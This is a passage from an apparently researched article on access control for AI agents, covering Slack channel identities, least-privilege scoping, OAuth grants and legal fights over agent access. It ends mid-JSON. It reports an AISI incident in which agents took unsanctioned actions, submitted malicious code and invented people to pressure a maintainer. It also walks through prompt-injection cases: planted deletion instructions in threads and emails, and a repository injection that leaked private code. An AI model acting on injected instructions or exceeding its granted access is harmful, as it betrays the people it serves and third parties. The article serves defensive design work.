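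The channel's member list thus becomes a kind of access control list. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), a security company's analysis, repeats a warning in Anthropic's documentation that access attached to a public channel goes to anyone who joins it. In most Slack workspaces, anyone can join a public channel. Slack's GitHub integration instead uses each person's own GitHub token, so it shows people only what they could already see.

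Anthropic provides ways to contain this. Each private channel has a separate identity, and Claude does not carry information from it into the wider workspace. Administrators can match a channel's access to that of its least privileged member, and on the Enterprise plan they can also restrict who can invoke Claude. Revoking one identity ends its access everywhere, which is much easier than checking dozens of personal accounts.

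Anthropic's argument that a shared channel can never expose someone's private documents, because no personal credentials are involved, seems too strong. Tenable found that for services such as Google Drive, the channel uses the sign-in of the administrator who connected the service. If that administrator connected a personal account instead of one created for Claude, everyone in the channel would be using Claude under the administrator's authority.

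### The reply that access should follow the requester

Girouard, in *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, argues that an agent responding to a person's request should act under that person's authority, using a credential created for the request and valid for minutes. The agent should use its own identity only for work that nobody asked for at the time, such as a nightly job. Girouard works for Keycard, which sells a product that does this. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control*, also from a vendor, supports giving agents a separate identity but objects that, in a channel, the connected services aren't told who made the request, so they can't apply rules that depend on who that person is. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likewise says that agent identity solves attribution but not authorization.

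The damage a planted instruction can do depends partly on whose access the agent has. Girouard's demonstration agent reads up to 200 earlier messages from a thread before it answers, and anyone in the channel could have written them. Someone could hide an instruction there to retrieve and delete every record, which the agent might follow when another person later asks an innocent question. If the agent uses one standing account for everybody, it can reach all the records that account covers, but if it holds only the second person's credential, it can reach only what that person could. This reduces the possible damage, but offers little protection if the second person has broad access, as a head of finance might.

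The same reasoning applies to approvals. At a Keycard staff meeting, a colleague clicked a button to approve deleting an issue in a project tracker. The system checked whether that colleague was allowed to delete it and refused. An agent that treats everyone in the channel as one principal would have accepted the click.

Per-person access takes more work to run. Each person has to authorise the agent at each service, so a team of 50 with eight services may need 400 grants where a shared identity needs eight. The agent can get the sender's Slack identity from Slack, but the payment service doesn't recognise that identity, so someone must maintain a table that matches Slack accounts to accounts elsewhere. An early version of Keycard's agent matched accounts incorrectly. An attacker could send a colleague a forged consent link and, once the colleague logged in, act with the colleague's access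 and under the colleague's name.

Girouard concedes that an agent serving a whole channel should usually have its own identity. The remaining dispute is whether the agent should also check the requester's permissions. Anthropic said in June that it planned to add an "identity-aware overlay", under which Claude would act only if both the channel's profile and the requesting user's own permissions allowed it. It also planned grants that would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access.

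The overlay does not appear to have shipped. Anthropic states in its current documentation that what Claude can do in a channel never changes with who asked. *Personal connectors*, another page of the documentation, confirms that Claude can read and summarise a document for someone whose own account can't open it, if the channel's connection has access.

People can now let Claude use their own calendar or email for a task they post in a channel, though an older version of the documentation ruled out personal connections there. Claude asks first, uses that person's permissions and records the work under that person's name. Other people's requests in the thread still run with the channel's access. This lets requesters add their own access, whereas the overlay would remove any access Claude has that the requester lacks.

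### Only what everyone allows

The overlay would be a partial version of the rule that sets the permission ceiling in Silverlock's Agent Access Model. Let *U* be the set of operations the user may perform, *S* those the agent service may perform, *T* those the task covers, and *R* those the owner of the resource permits. The agent's authority *A* is what all four sets have in common:

*A* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *T* ∩ *R*

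For the refund, *U* contains refunds of up to 200 euros on any order, and *S* contains refunds of up to 100 euros. *T* contains one refund of up to 80 euros on order 4417. Suppose the payment service permits refunds up to the price paid, which was 120 euros for this order. *A* then contains one refund of up to 80 euros on order 4417. For the amounts alone, this is the same as taking the smallest of the four limits, but the sets also cover which order is being refunded and who is asking.

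| Request | User | Agent service | Task | Payment service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: 80 euros on order 4417 | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Dana: 90 euros on order 4417 | yes | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Dana: 150 euros on order 4417 | yes | no | no | no | refused |
| Dana: 80 euros on an earlier order | yes | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Smith: 80 euros on order 4417 | no | yes | yes | yes | refused |

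The fourth row stops the injected email and the fifth stops Smith, so the rule handles both forms of the confused deputy.

The argument for the rule is that each party may have a good reason to refuse that the others don't know about. Dana's manager decides how far to trust Dana. The administrator of the agent service may think an agent is easier to trick than Dana and set a lower limit for that reason. The task records what Dana wants today, and the payment service has a record of what the customer paid. If so, one party's approval should never override another's refusal. A mistake in one set then does harm only where the other three also permit the operation. This protection is lost if the sets are copies of each other. For example, if an administrator gives the agent service exactly Dana's permissions, the service's set won't block anything that Dana's set allows.

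A strict intersection also assumes that the work never needs an operation that one of the parties isn't allowed to perform. But Hardy's compiler had to write to the statistics file, which its users were not allowed to touch, so a strict intersection would have stopped it from doing its job. The support desk could have the same problem if, before a refund, the agent needs to check the customer's fraud score, which support workers aren't allowed to see. A sensible solution is to have a separate component look up the score with its own authority and return only "proceed" or "stop". The other is to decide for each request whose authority applies, as Hardy wanted and as Girouard's agent does.

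The rule also requires a user, but nobody is making a request when a nightly job runs. Silverlock therefore uses the authority of whoever set up the task or of a system that stands in for them. This works if someone is willing to take responsibility for the job. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the intersection can only shrink further, so the first agent needs a credential it can narrow before passing it on.

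### When a shared agent has already read the data

All three arrangements control what an agent may fetch, but Silverlock describes a case in which the problem arises after the data has been fetched. An agent serves a channel that includes Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. It summarises a thread that draws on a source only Alice can read. Bob then asks the agent a question, and its answer could reveal information from that source.

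If the agent acts as the user, it uses Bob's permissions to answer Bob's question, and the revenue system would refuse a query for the figures. But the agent doesn't need to query it, because the figures are already in the text that its model is working from. The intersection has the same gap, since Bob's permissions would limit only new requests, not the use of figures already retrieved. With agent identity, Bob gets the figures if the channel's account can read them. An administrator can prevent that by leaving the revenue system out of the channel's profile, but then Alice can't use it there either.

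Both safe options make the agent less useful. The firm can run a separate session for each person, but then the agent can't use all the information it has to help Alice and Bob with their shared problem. Or the firm can restrict the agent to what everyone in the channel may see, which is the intersection of their permissions. In a channel of 20 people, one new intern could reduce the agent's access to almost nothing. Saved answers also create a risk. If the agent works out an answer for Alice and then reuses it for Bob, it leaks the data without making a new request that a broker could refuse.

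Posting is as risky as answering. Before writing in a channel, the agent would have to check that every current member may see the content, and if not, send it privately to the person who asked. Girouard hasn't built a complete check like this and hasn't seen any vendor demonstrate one that accounts for people joining and leaving. People who join a channel later can usually read its earlier messages. Claude Tag screens results from personal connections for sensitive content before posting them, but Anthropic notes that the screen doesn't consider whether the other people in the channel have the same access. Alice can choose to review each result herself, but the decision then depends on her knowing what Bob may see.

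Silverlock does not think anyone can yet build the whole chain of controls, and suggests labelling each piece of data with the permission under which the agent obtained it. Without such labels, the model has to keep track of who may know what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 models do this in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In one of their three tests, a model guarded confidential information, such as a salary database. An HR director was entitled to answers but an engineer was not, and some of the simulated users lied about their authorisation or played a role to get around the rules. A privacy score measured how well the model avoided unauthorised disclosure, and a utility score measured how well it served authorised users.

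| Model | Privacy score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two GPT models kept secrets largely by being unhelpful, often failing to answer people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 came closest to both protecting secrets and answering authorized people. Privacy also declined as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a model that passes a single access test may still fail during a long conversation in a busy channel.

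In another test, people of different rank gave a model instructions, and it had to work out which to follow and then carry them out. GPT-5.6 Sol executed instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when they were compatible and 86.8% of the time when they conflicted. This supports Anthropic's premise that several people directing an agent at once is a distinct problem, but not necessarily Anthropic's solution.

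Another AI model played the users in the privacy test, and human raters checked only a sample of the cases. Stronger models have come out since, but even a model with a better score wouldn't work as an access control, because Bob can keep asking and needs only one answer. Yang and colleagues recommend authorization checks outside the model and warn that filtering requests may not be enough, since the filter they tried had mixed effects.

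### Whether the user's consent is enough

Dana's shop can settle most of these questions itself, because it employs her, runs the agent and has a contract with the payment service. A private person who sends an agent to a bank or a shop can't settle most of them alone. The OAuth standard calls that person the resource owner, but here the term means the organisation that runs the system and sets its rules. The two uses conflict in the case of a bank account, because the money belongs to the customer but the bank runs the system.

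One could argue that the customer's consent is enough because the customer may already check the balance and make payments through a browser, and an agent is another tool for doing the same things. On this view, the bank has nothing further to agree to. The bank can reply that an agent, unlike a browser, decides what to click. An agent that reads a malicious web page might send a payment the customer never wanted, and the bank would have to deal with the consequences.

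In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent in because the risk to clients and to the bank was too great. Hong (2026) reports in *You don’t want rogue agents* that the bank blocks agents it detects trying to get into accounts with customers' banking credentials. The timing was awkward for Meta, which in September had launched Muse, a personal agent with financial advice as one of its main features.

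The refusal covers less than the headlines suggested. A JPMorgan spokesperson said that the bank supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, companies that connect accounts to other services. Muse uses one such company, Plaid, to see balances and transactions. So JPMorgan accepts a customer's consent given through a route the bank has approved, but objects to an agent logging in as the customer, which is much the same objection that led to OAuth.

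In August the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The assistants could analyse portfolios and place trades that the user approved, but could not make payments or withdraw money, the operations a thief would want most. In the notation above, Scalable Capital chose a larger *R* than JPMorgan did.

Amazon's case against Perplexity raised a related question: whether a user's consent is enough to let an agent access a system someone else owns. Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that the assistant did this without identifying itself and against Amazon's terms. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court temporarily barred Perplexity from doing so. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the district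 court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the users' permission made no difference.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both apply to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon, with the help of a tool. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the ruling and pointed to the court's concern that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to criminal liability.

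This is close to the argument that an agent acts as its user, and the court accepted the premise that the agent is a tool. But it decided what those two laws mean by access only to the extent needed for a temporary order. It did not hold that Amazon must give agents access. The reasoning also depends on how the assistant is built, so a court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its developer's computers and signs in from there. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

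Amazon then began blocking Muse from its shop on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the agent. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both moves rely on contract law (the conditions of use that customers accept) rather than hacking law. So even where an agent's visit is not a crime, the site's owner can block it and sue over the terms.

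Amazon also objected that Muse seems to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that passwords go into secure storage and that the agent can use them without seeing them. A permission broker provides this kind of protection, but it doesn't address Amazon's complaint that nobody asked its permission.

Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are working on a protocol, nicknamed Poppy, that would let a personal agent identify itself to a business and show that it has the customer's permission. The business could then set different rules for agents than for people. It could also refuse agents more easily, which gives the developers of unwelcome agents a reason not to adopt the protocol.

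## How much access a task needs

People set three of the four limits in the intersection rule in advance and seldom change them. The fourth, the set *T* of operations that the task covers, differs with every request, so someone or something has to work it out each time. This was easy for Dana's refund because she named one order and one amount. If she had written "please sort out the complaint that came in this morning", the broker would have had much less information to work from.

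### A role, a task and a single action

Least privilege gives a principal only the permissions its job needs, but "job" can mean at least three things here.

| Least privilege for | What the agent may do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's role | Read every order, refund up to 200 euros on any of them, read and answer the support mailbox | As long as Dana has the job |
| The task | Read order 4417, refund it once for up to 80 euros, email its customer once | Until the task ends |
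| The next action | Email the customer of order 4417 | One call |

Permissions for human staff are mostly set by role, because nobody can write a new set for each task a colleague takes on. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents are the first principals for which per-task limits can be enforced, because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read.

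*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies least privilege to the arguments of a call and to how much of the result the model receives. For example, if the order record includes the customer's date of birth, a broker could remove that field because neither the refund nor the email needs it.

A broker needs a limit for the whole task, even if it checks every action. It receives each action only when the agent proposes it, and by then the agent may have read a malicious email. "Refund order 3902 for 60 euros" is a very narrow request, but the broker can detect that it is wrong only by comparing it with the task's limit, which the broker should preferably fix before the agent reads anything.

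### Two ways to make the refund

What a task needs also depends on how the agent goes about it. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on plans. Let *g* be the goal and Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) the set of plans that reach it to a required standard of quality, *q*. *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and *G* is the set that the current grant provides. The agent should look for a plan

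π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

In words, the plan must do the job well enough and require nothing outside the grant.

Suppose *G* is the task row of the table above. In plan 1, the agent opens order 4417 by its number, refunds it and writes to the address on the order. In plan 2, the agent exports the whole customer table, searches it for the customer's name, uses that record to find the order, and then issues the same refund and writes to the same address.

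| Permission | In the grant *G* | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 4417 | yes | needed | needed |
| Refund it once, up to 80 euros | yes | needed | needed |
| Email its customer once | yes | needed | needed |
| Read the whole customer table | no | not needed | needed |

Both plans give the customer 80 euros, but only plan 1 meets the condition. If the grant had included the customer table, both plans would have met it, so the condition alone would not have led the agent to choose plan 1. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to compare the plans that meet the condition by how much they expose, what they cost and how much effort they require from the user. If no plan meets it, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a smaller result or ask Dana what she meant.

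Trimming a plan's permissions is not enough to achieve least privilege. Plan 2 needs the customer table, so even a perfect optimiser starting from plan 2 would keep that permission.

Some plans also can't be ranked. The agent could find the order number by searching Dana's mailbox for the receipt, which exposes her correspondence, or by searching the day's orders, which exposes strangers' purchases. For such cases, Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting the adequate plans and what each one exposes.

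### No single smallest grant

Even with a fixed plan, there may be no single smallest grant. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permission tables that Google publishes for its APIs and that Microsoft publishes for Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. Xu generated tasks from the way the tables group operations and listed the minimal grants that would cover each task. Depending on the type of authorisation, 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks had at least two minimal grants, each allowing something the other did not. The same was true of 3.2% of Google tasks built in a similar way.

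For example, either of two scopes allows reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` scope covers 286 methods in 10 services and includes permission to change data. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope covers 565 methods in 27 services but permits only reading. A firm would choose the first as the narrower scope if it mainly fears leaks, and the second if it mainly fears damage.

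Official risk ratings don't distinguish between many of these competing permissions. Microsoft rates almost every permission from 1 to 4, but in the two main types of authorisation, 67.4% and 74.4% of the competing pairs have the same rating. In one pair rated 4, one permission reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11.

In Xu's tasks, six leading models chose from pools of minimal and larger grants, and picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another option matched or beat their choice on all four of Xu's measures of risk. These results show that "the minimum necessary access" is sometimes a judgement about which risk matters more. The tasks come from the tables, not from agents at work, so the percentages don't show how often a deployed agent would face such a choice. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems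 better than letting the agent pick.

### Templates, and models that read the task

A template is a list of permissions that someone writes in advance for one kind of task. A refund template would have blanks for the order and the amount, which the broker fills in from Dana's request. People can read and test it before any agent runs, and no email can alter it. Templates work well for refunds, which are very similar, but less well for "sort out the complaint", which could end in a refund, a replacement or an apology. A template that covers all of these is almost as broad as a role.

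It is also hard to derive a template from the instructions an agent follows. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

The alternative is for a model to read each request and predict which permissions it needs. Noyan tried this with 600 requests written for an invented company with six departments. Each request had a label listing which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Noyan then compared it with an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task, giving riskier permissions more weight.

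| What limits the agent | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks that lack a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| The department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| The model's prediction | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Per-task limits remove far more access than roles do, but about a fifth of the tasks then fail or need a request for more. The middle column slightly overstates the model's benefit, because it includes the removal of permissions that a task needed. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that deployment would require fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a needed permission and an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed at its main setting, but it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they didn't need, compared with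 23% for RoBERTa-large.

A better model would fix only part of this. One permission, to read the database, accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk. It allows both looking up order 4417 and exporting the customer table, so even a perfect prediction would not distinguish the two refund plans. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than improving the model.

Attackers can also target the prediction. If they get text into the task description, the model will grant too much access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a design for coding agents that reduces this risk by predicting the scope and setting it as the limit for the whole task before the software has any text from the code repository or any tool output. At the support desk, the prediction would have to rely on Dana's own words and not on the customer's email. If she pastes the email into her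 request, the protection is lost.

### A solver that covers the plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions after the agent has made a plan. The agent lists the calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the minimal set of scopes that permits them all. If the user hasn't yet granted some of these scopes, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse. MiniScope then checks every call and attaches the user's real credential only to those the grant covers.

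For the calculation, let *x<sub>v</sub>* be 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 if it does not. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it opens, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set of scopes that permit call *i*. The solver minimises

Σ<sub>v</sub> cost(*v*) · *x<sub>v</sub>*, subject to Σ<sub>v ∈ C<sub>i</sub></sub> *x<sub>v</sub>* ≥ 1 for every call *i*

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access overall than choosing scopes for all the calls together. Suppose one scope for looking up orders opens 30 methods and one for refunds opens another 30, while a support scope that permits both calls opens 40. Choosing call by call opens 60 methods, so the solver picks the support scope. Such choices are common in real services. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorised through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

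Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared it with an agent with no enforcement, a system that asked permission for each method, and a separate language model that picked the scopes.

- MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time of the agent without enforcement.
- Proprietary language models found the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. The worst model's choices opened, on average, 2.19 times as many methods as necessary on requests that spanned several applications.
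- Over three simulated months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on their habits. A user simulated by a language model confirmed a quarter as often as under permission per method.

They also applied the solver to real products and found that six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than their advertised functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that gave it access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The connector could change and delete emails, although the interface offered only reading. These figures are from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

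The comparison with language models is less informative than it looks, because the correct answer was defined as the solver's output. Counting the methods a scope allows is also a crude measure of risk, since it treats reading a message and deleting one as equal. In Xu's BigQuery example, a plain count favours the scope that can change data. Zhu and colleagues do let developers use a different measure.

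The more serious limitation is that the solver accepts whatever plan the agent submits. If the agent submits plan 2, MiniScope will ask Dana to approve access to the customer table, and she has to notice that the request is odd. MiniScope also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a scope it has been granted, such as a general refund scope that covers every order.

### Getting the agent to plan modestly

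Agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) measured this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios that each offer three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager and can either submit the usual personnel form or overwrite the company's database directly. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.

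*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran these scenarios on eight models and added labels such as "administer, cost 8/10" to the tools. Without labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 38.4% of scenarios. Labels halved this to 19.1%. But the share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%, because it tended to try each ordinary tool once and then switch to a powerful one. When the prompt also told it to prefer low privilege and to retry, the share rose to 51.1%.

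Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It escalated early in 1.5% of scenarios, but it usually gave up after the errors and completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Newer models may behave differently. Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as a low-effort complement to enforcement, which seems right. A label might discourage Dana's agent from exporting the customer table when the order lookup times out, but the agent can't export the table if its grant excludes it.

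### Staged grants

Sometimes an agent has to read some data before it can determine what access it needs. If a user asks it to refund "the customer with the broken lamp", it has to find the order first. Zhou and Zhang propose granting access in stages. The agent would first get read-only access to today's complaints and the matching orders. Once it has identified the order, it would request the refund as a separate step.

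In 98.8% to 99.5% of the 23,448 Google workflows Xu checked, requesting access step by step led to the same minimum access as requesting everything at once. This is evidence against the worry that an agent that asks step by step will collect more access.

A bigger worry is that the agent reads the customer's email in the first stage, before it writes its next request. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to answer an email. The agent gets read-only access, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete messages. An attentive user will notice that they didn't ask for a deletion.

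CapScope's early ceiling doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it can't adapt to what the agent discovers. A broker could combine the two approaches. Before the agent reads anything, the broker would set a ceiling of one refund, up to 200 euros, on an order with a complaint from today. The agent could then use what it learns to choose which order to refund, but not to raise the ceiling.

### Harmless permissions that combine

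Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. It is useful for an agent to read the customer table for a monthly report, or to email customers, but an agent that can do both could email the table to a stranger. The programmer Simon Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A broker that checks permissions one at a time will miss such combinations. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. Separate checks would approve the forbidden pair because each permission is allowed on its own.

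Noyan tested three rules against such pairs. One removes the permission to make web requests from any agent that can also read the database, except in the data department. The rules never took effect when the model had already narrowed the permissions. With only the role limits in place, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the pair and were blocked only because the role included both. Noyan therefore suggests letting the agent use either permission and blocking the other only if the agent then tries to use it, though nobody has tested this version.

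The broker would also need to keep a record of what the agent has already done. An agent could read the table, give up its read permission and then obtain permission to send email. It would never hold both permissions at once, but the data would still be in its context.

The same problem arises when the permissions belong to different agents, which is the subject of *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026). The agents' limits can also add up. In one of the paper's examples, a task allows one purchase, but two helper agents each have permission to buy one item, so together they can buy two. Likewise, two helpers with permission for one 80-euro refund each could pay Dana's customer 160 euros, unless they share one limit.

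An agent can also gain new authority during a task. In another of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on a read-only cloud computer, but the provider returns an administrator's credential. The price, order and receipt are all correct. Zhu and Wang would withhold the credential until a separate check establishes what it can do.

Dana's refund involves the whole trifecta. The customer's email is untrusted, the order is private and the reply goes outside the firm, so a ban on the combination would block the task. The combination is acceptable here because each permission is narrow. The agent can read one order and write to one address, which the broker takes from the order and not from the email. An injected instruction could therefore only make the agent send the customer details of their own order.

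### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) addresses tasks whose needs keep changing. Its example is a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting site GitHub. An older, broad type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools for every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools for that repository. In one reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might concern another repository.

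One proposal gives the agent a small permanent baseline of permissions. The agent can borrow more within limits that the owner sets, but never in a forbidden combination. Each loan has a time limit, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Holding borrowed permissions also uses up a budget that slowly refills. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses, and can save some by returning a permission early.

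The price per minute, ρ, is

ρ = *s* · Σ<sub>g</sub> *h<sub>g</sub>* · *w<sub>g</sub>*

The sum runs over the borrowed permissions. A permission's power, *w*, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The value *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The value *s* is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination already present in the session. If the ceiling forbids the trifecta, *s* is 1.5 when the session already contains one of the three elements and 3 when it contains two. The issuer of the permissions never grants the third.

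Suppose the assistant has to fix a build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, which are untrusted, so *s* is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write adds an outside channel, which raises *s* to 3 and the total power to 4, so the rate becomes 12 units a minute. An assistant that borrows both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 units. One that reads for six minutes to find the fault, then writes for six minutes and returns both permissions, uses 93, including a small surcharge for the repeated request.

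In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent borrow one private repository after another. It gets eight and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs out. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish, including one made after the loans end, because the session still counts as having seen private data.

Both examples come from a simulation with numbers that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the model, so they aren't evidence that it works. In the simulated attack, the ceiling prevented the leak. The budget still let the agent read eight private repositories, and Parkinson and colleagues concede that it limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. The prices are meant to make the agent plan more carefully. The experiment with labelled tools only modestly supports that, though it did not include a budget that could run out.

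### Internet access for downloading tools

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge and gave them open internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the gravest case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

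None of the agents escaped from the test environment. AISI had intended to let them download tools, but an open connection also let them create accounts, send messages and propose changes to other people's code. They therefore had much more access than the task required.

AISI advises caution in interpreting the case. It had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. It is also unclear to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

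A list of allowed sites might not have been enough, because programmers download tools from GitHub, which is also where the agent submitted the malicious code. A better rule would allow downloads but block posting and account creation. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests and requires a justification for internet access. More capable models could do more with the same access, and AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

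### Starting generously

The main objection to narrow grants is that they block useful work. When Anthropic used Claude Tag internally, it found that each connected system made the others more useful, since one answer might draw on a Slack thread, a document and a database. It reports that the teams that benefit most give Claude "generous access from the start" and reduce it later. Anthropic sells the product and gives no figures, but Noyan's results support the objection. If an agent fails at one task in five for lack of a permission, its users will soon demand a broader role for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system stops.

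The advice is weak because it assumes that someone will later reduce the access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Reducing access meets the same resistance as periodic access reviews, because an unused permission causes no trouble until someone misuses it.

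Anthropic's practical advice is more cautious than its slogan. The company tells administrators to start with a baseline in a few channels, read the audit trail and then add access "one deliberate grant at a time", which is close to starting narrow. How broad a grant is should probably depend on what can go wrong. A broad grant to read public product manuals carries little risk, but a broad grant to issue refunds can lose a lot of money before anyone reads the log.

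A firm can also measure how much work narrow limits would block before imposing them. Noyan describes a mode in which the system records what it would have refused but lets the agent continue. After a month, the support desk would know how many refunds its template would have blocked and which permissions were missing.

Usage records can then keep the template up to date. Under the elastic proposal, if an agent has borrowed the same permission in, say, 40 of its last 50 tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline. It also suggests removing permissions that nobody has used for some time. The owner decides whether to accept these suggestions, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but not that the agent can safely hold it permanently.

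A usage record shows only what the agent did, which may not be what the task required. If an agent has exported the customer table for every refund, the record will make it look as if refunds need that table. Whoever reviews the permission template has to ask whether the agent could have looked up the order instead.

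## How a grant is written into a credential

Suppose the broker has worked out that Dana's task needs permission to "refund order 4417, at most 80 euros, within ten minutes". The payment service can't check that sentence, so the broker has to write the order, amount and deadline into the credential attached to the refund request, in a form the service can check. Any limit the credential can't express has to be checked somewhere else before the refund is paid.

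### A plain scope

OAuth's usual place for a limit is the scope, a list of short strings separated by spaces. Each service chooses its own strings. If the payment service offers `orders:read` and `refunds:write`, Dana's grant becomes a token like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Service that should accept the token | Payment service |
| Person it represents | Dana |
| Scope | `refunds:write` |
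| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |

The token records the deadline as its expiry time but omits the order number and the 80-euro limit. For ten minutes, the agent can refund any order that Dana could, up to her limit of 200 euros per order.

OAuth lets each service define what its scopes mean, so the payment service could invent a scope such as `refund:4417:80`. It would then need a new string for every refund, and both the authorization server and the payment service would need custom code to parse these strings.

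### A structured request

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard also known as RFC 9396, define a better place for such limits. They point out that a scope can ask for read access to a profile but not for a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. Their standard adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of objects in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Dana's grant could look like this:

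```json
[
  {
    "type": "refund",
    "locations": ["payment-service"],
    "actions": ["create"],
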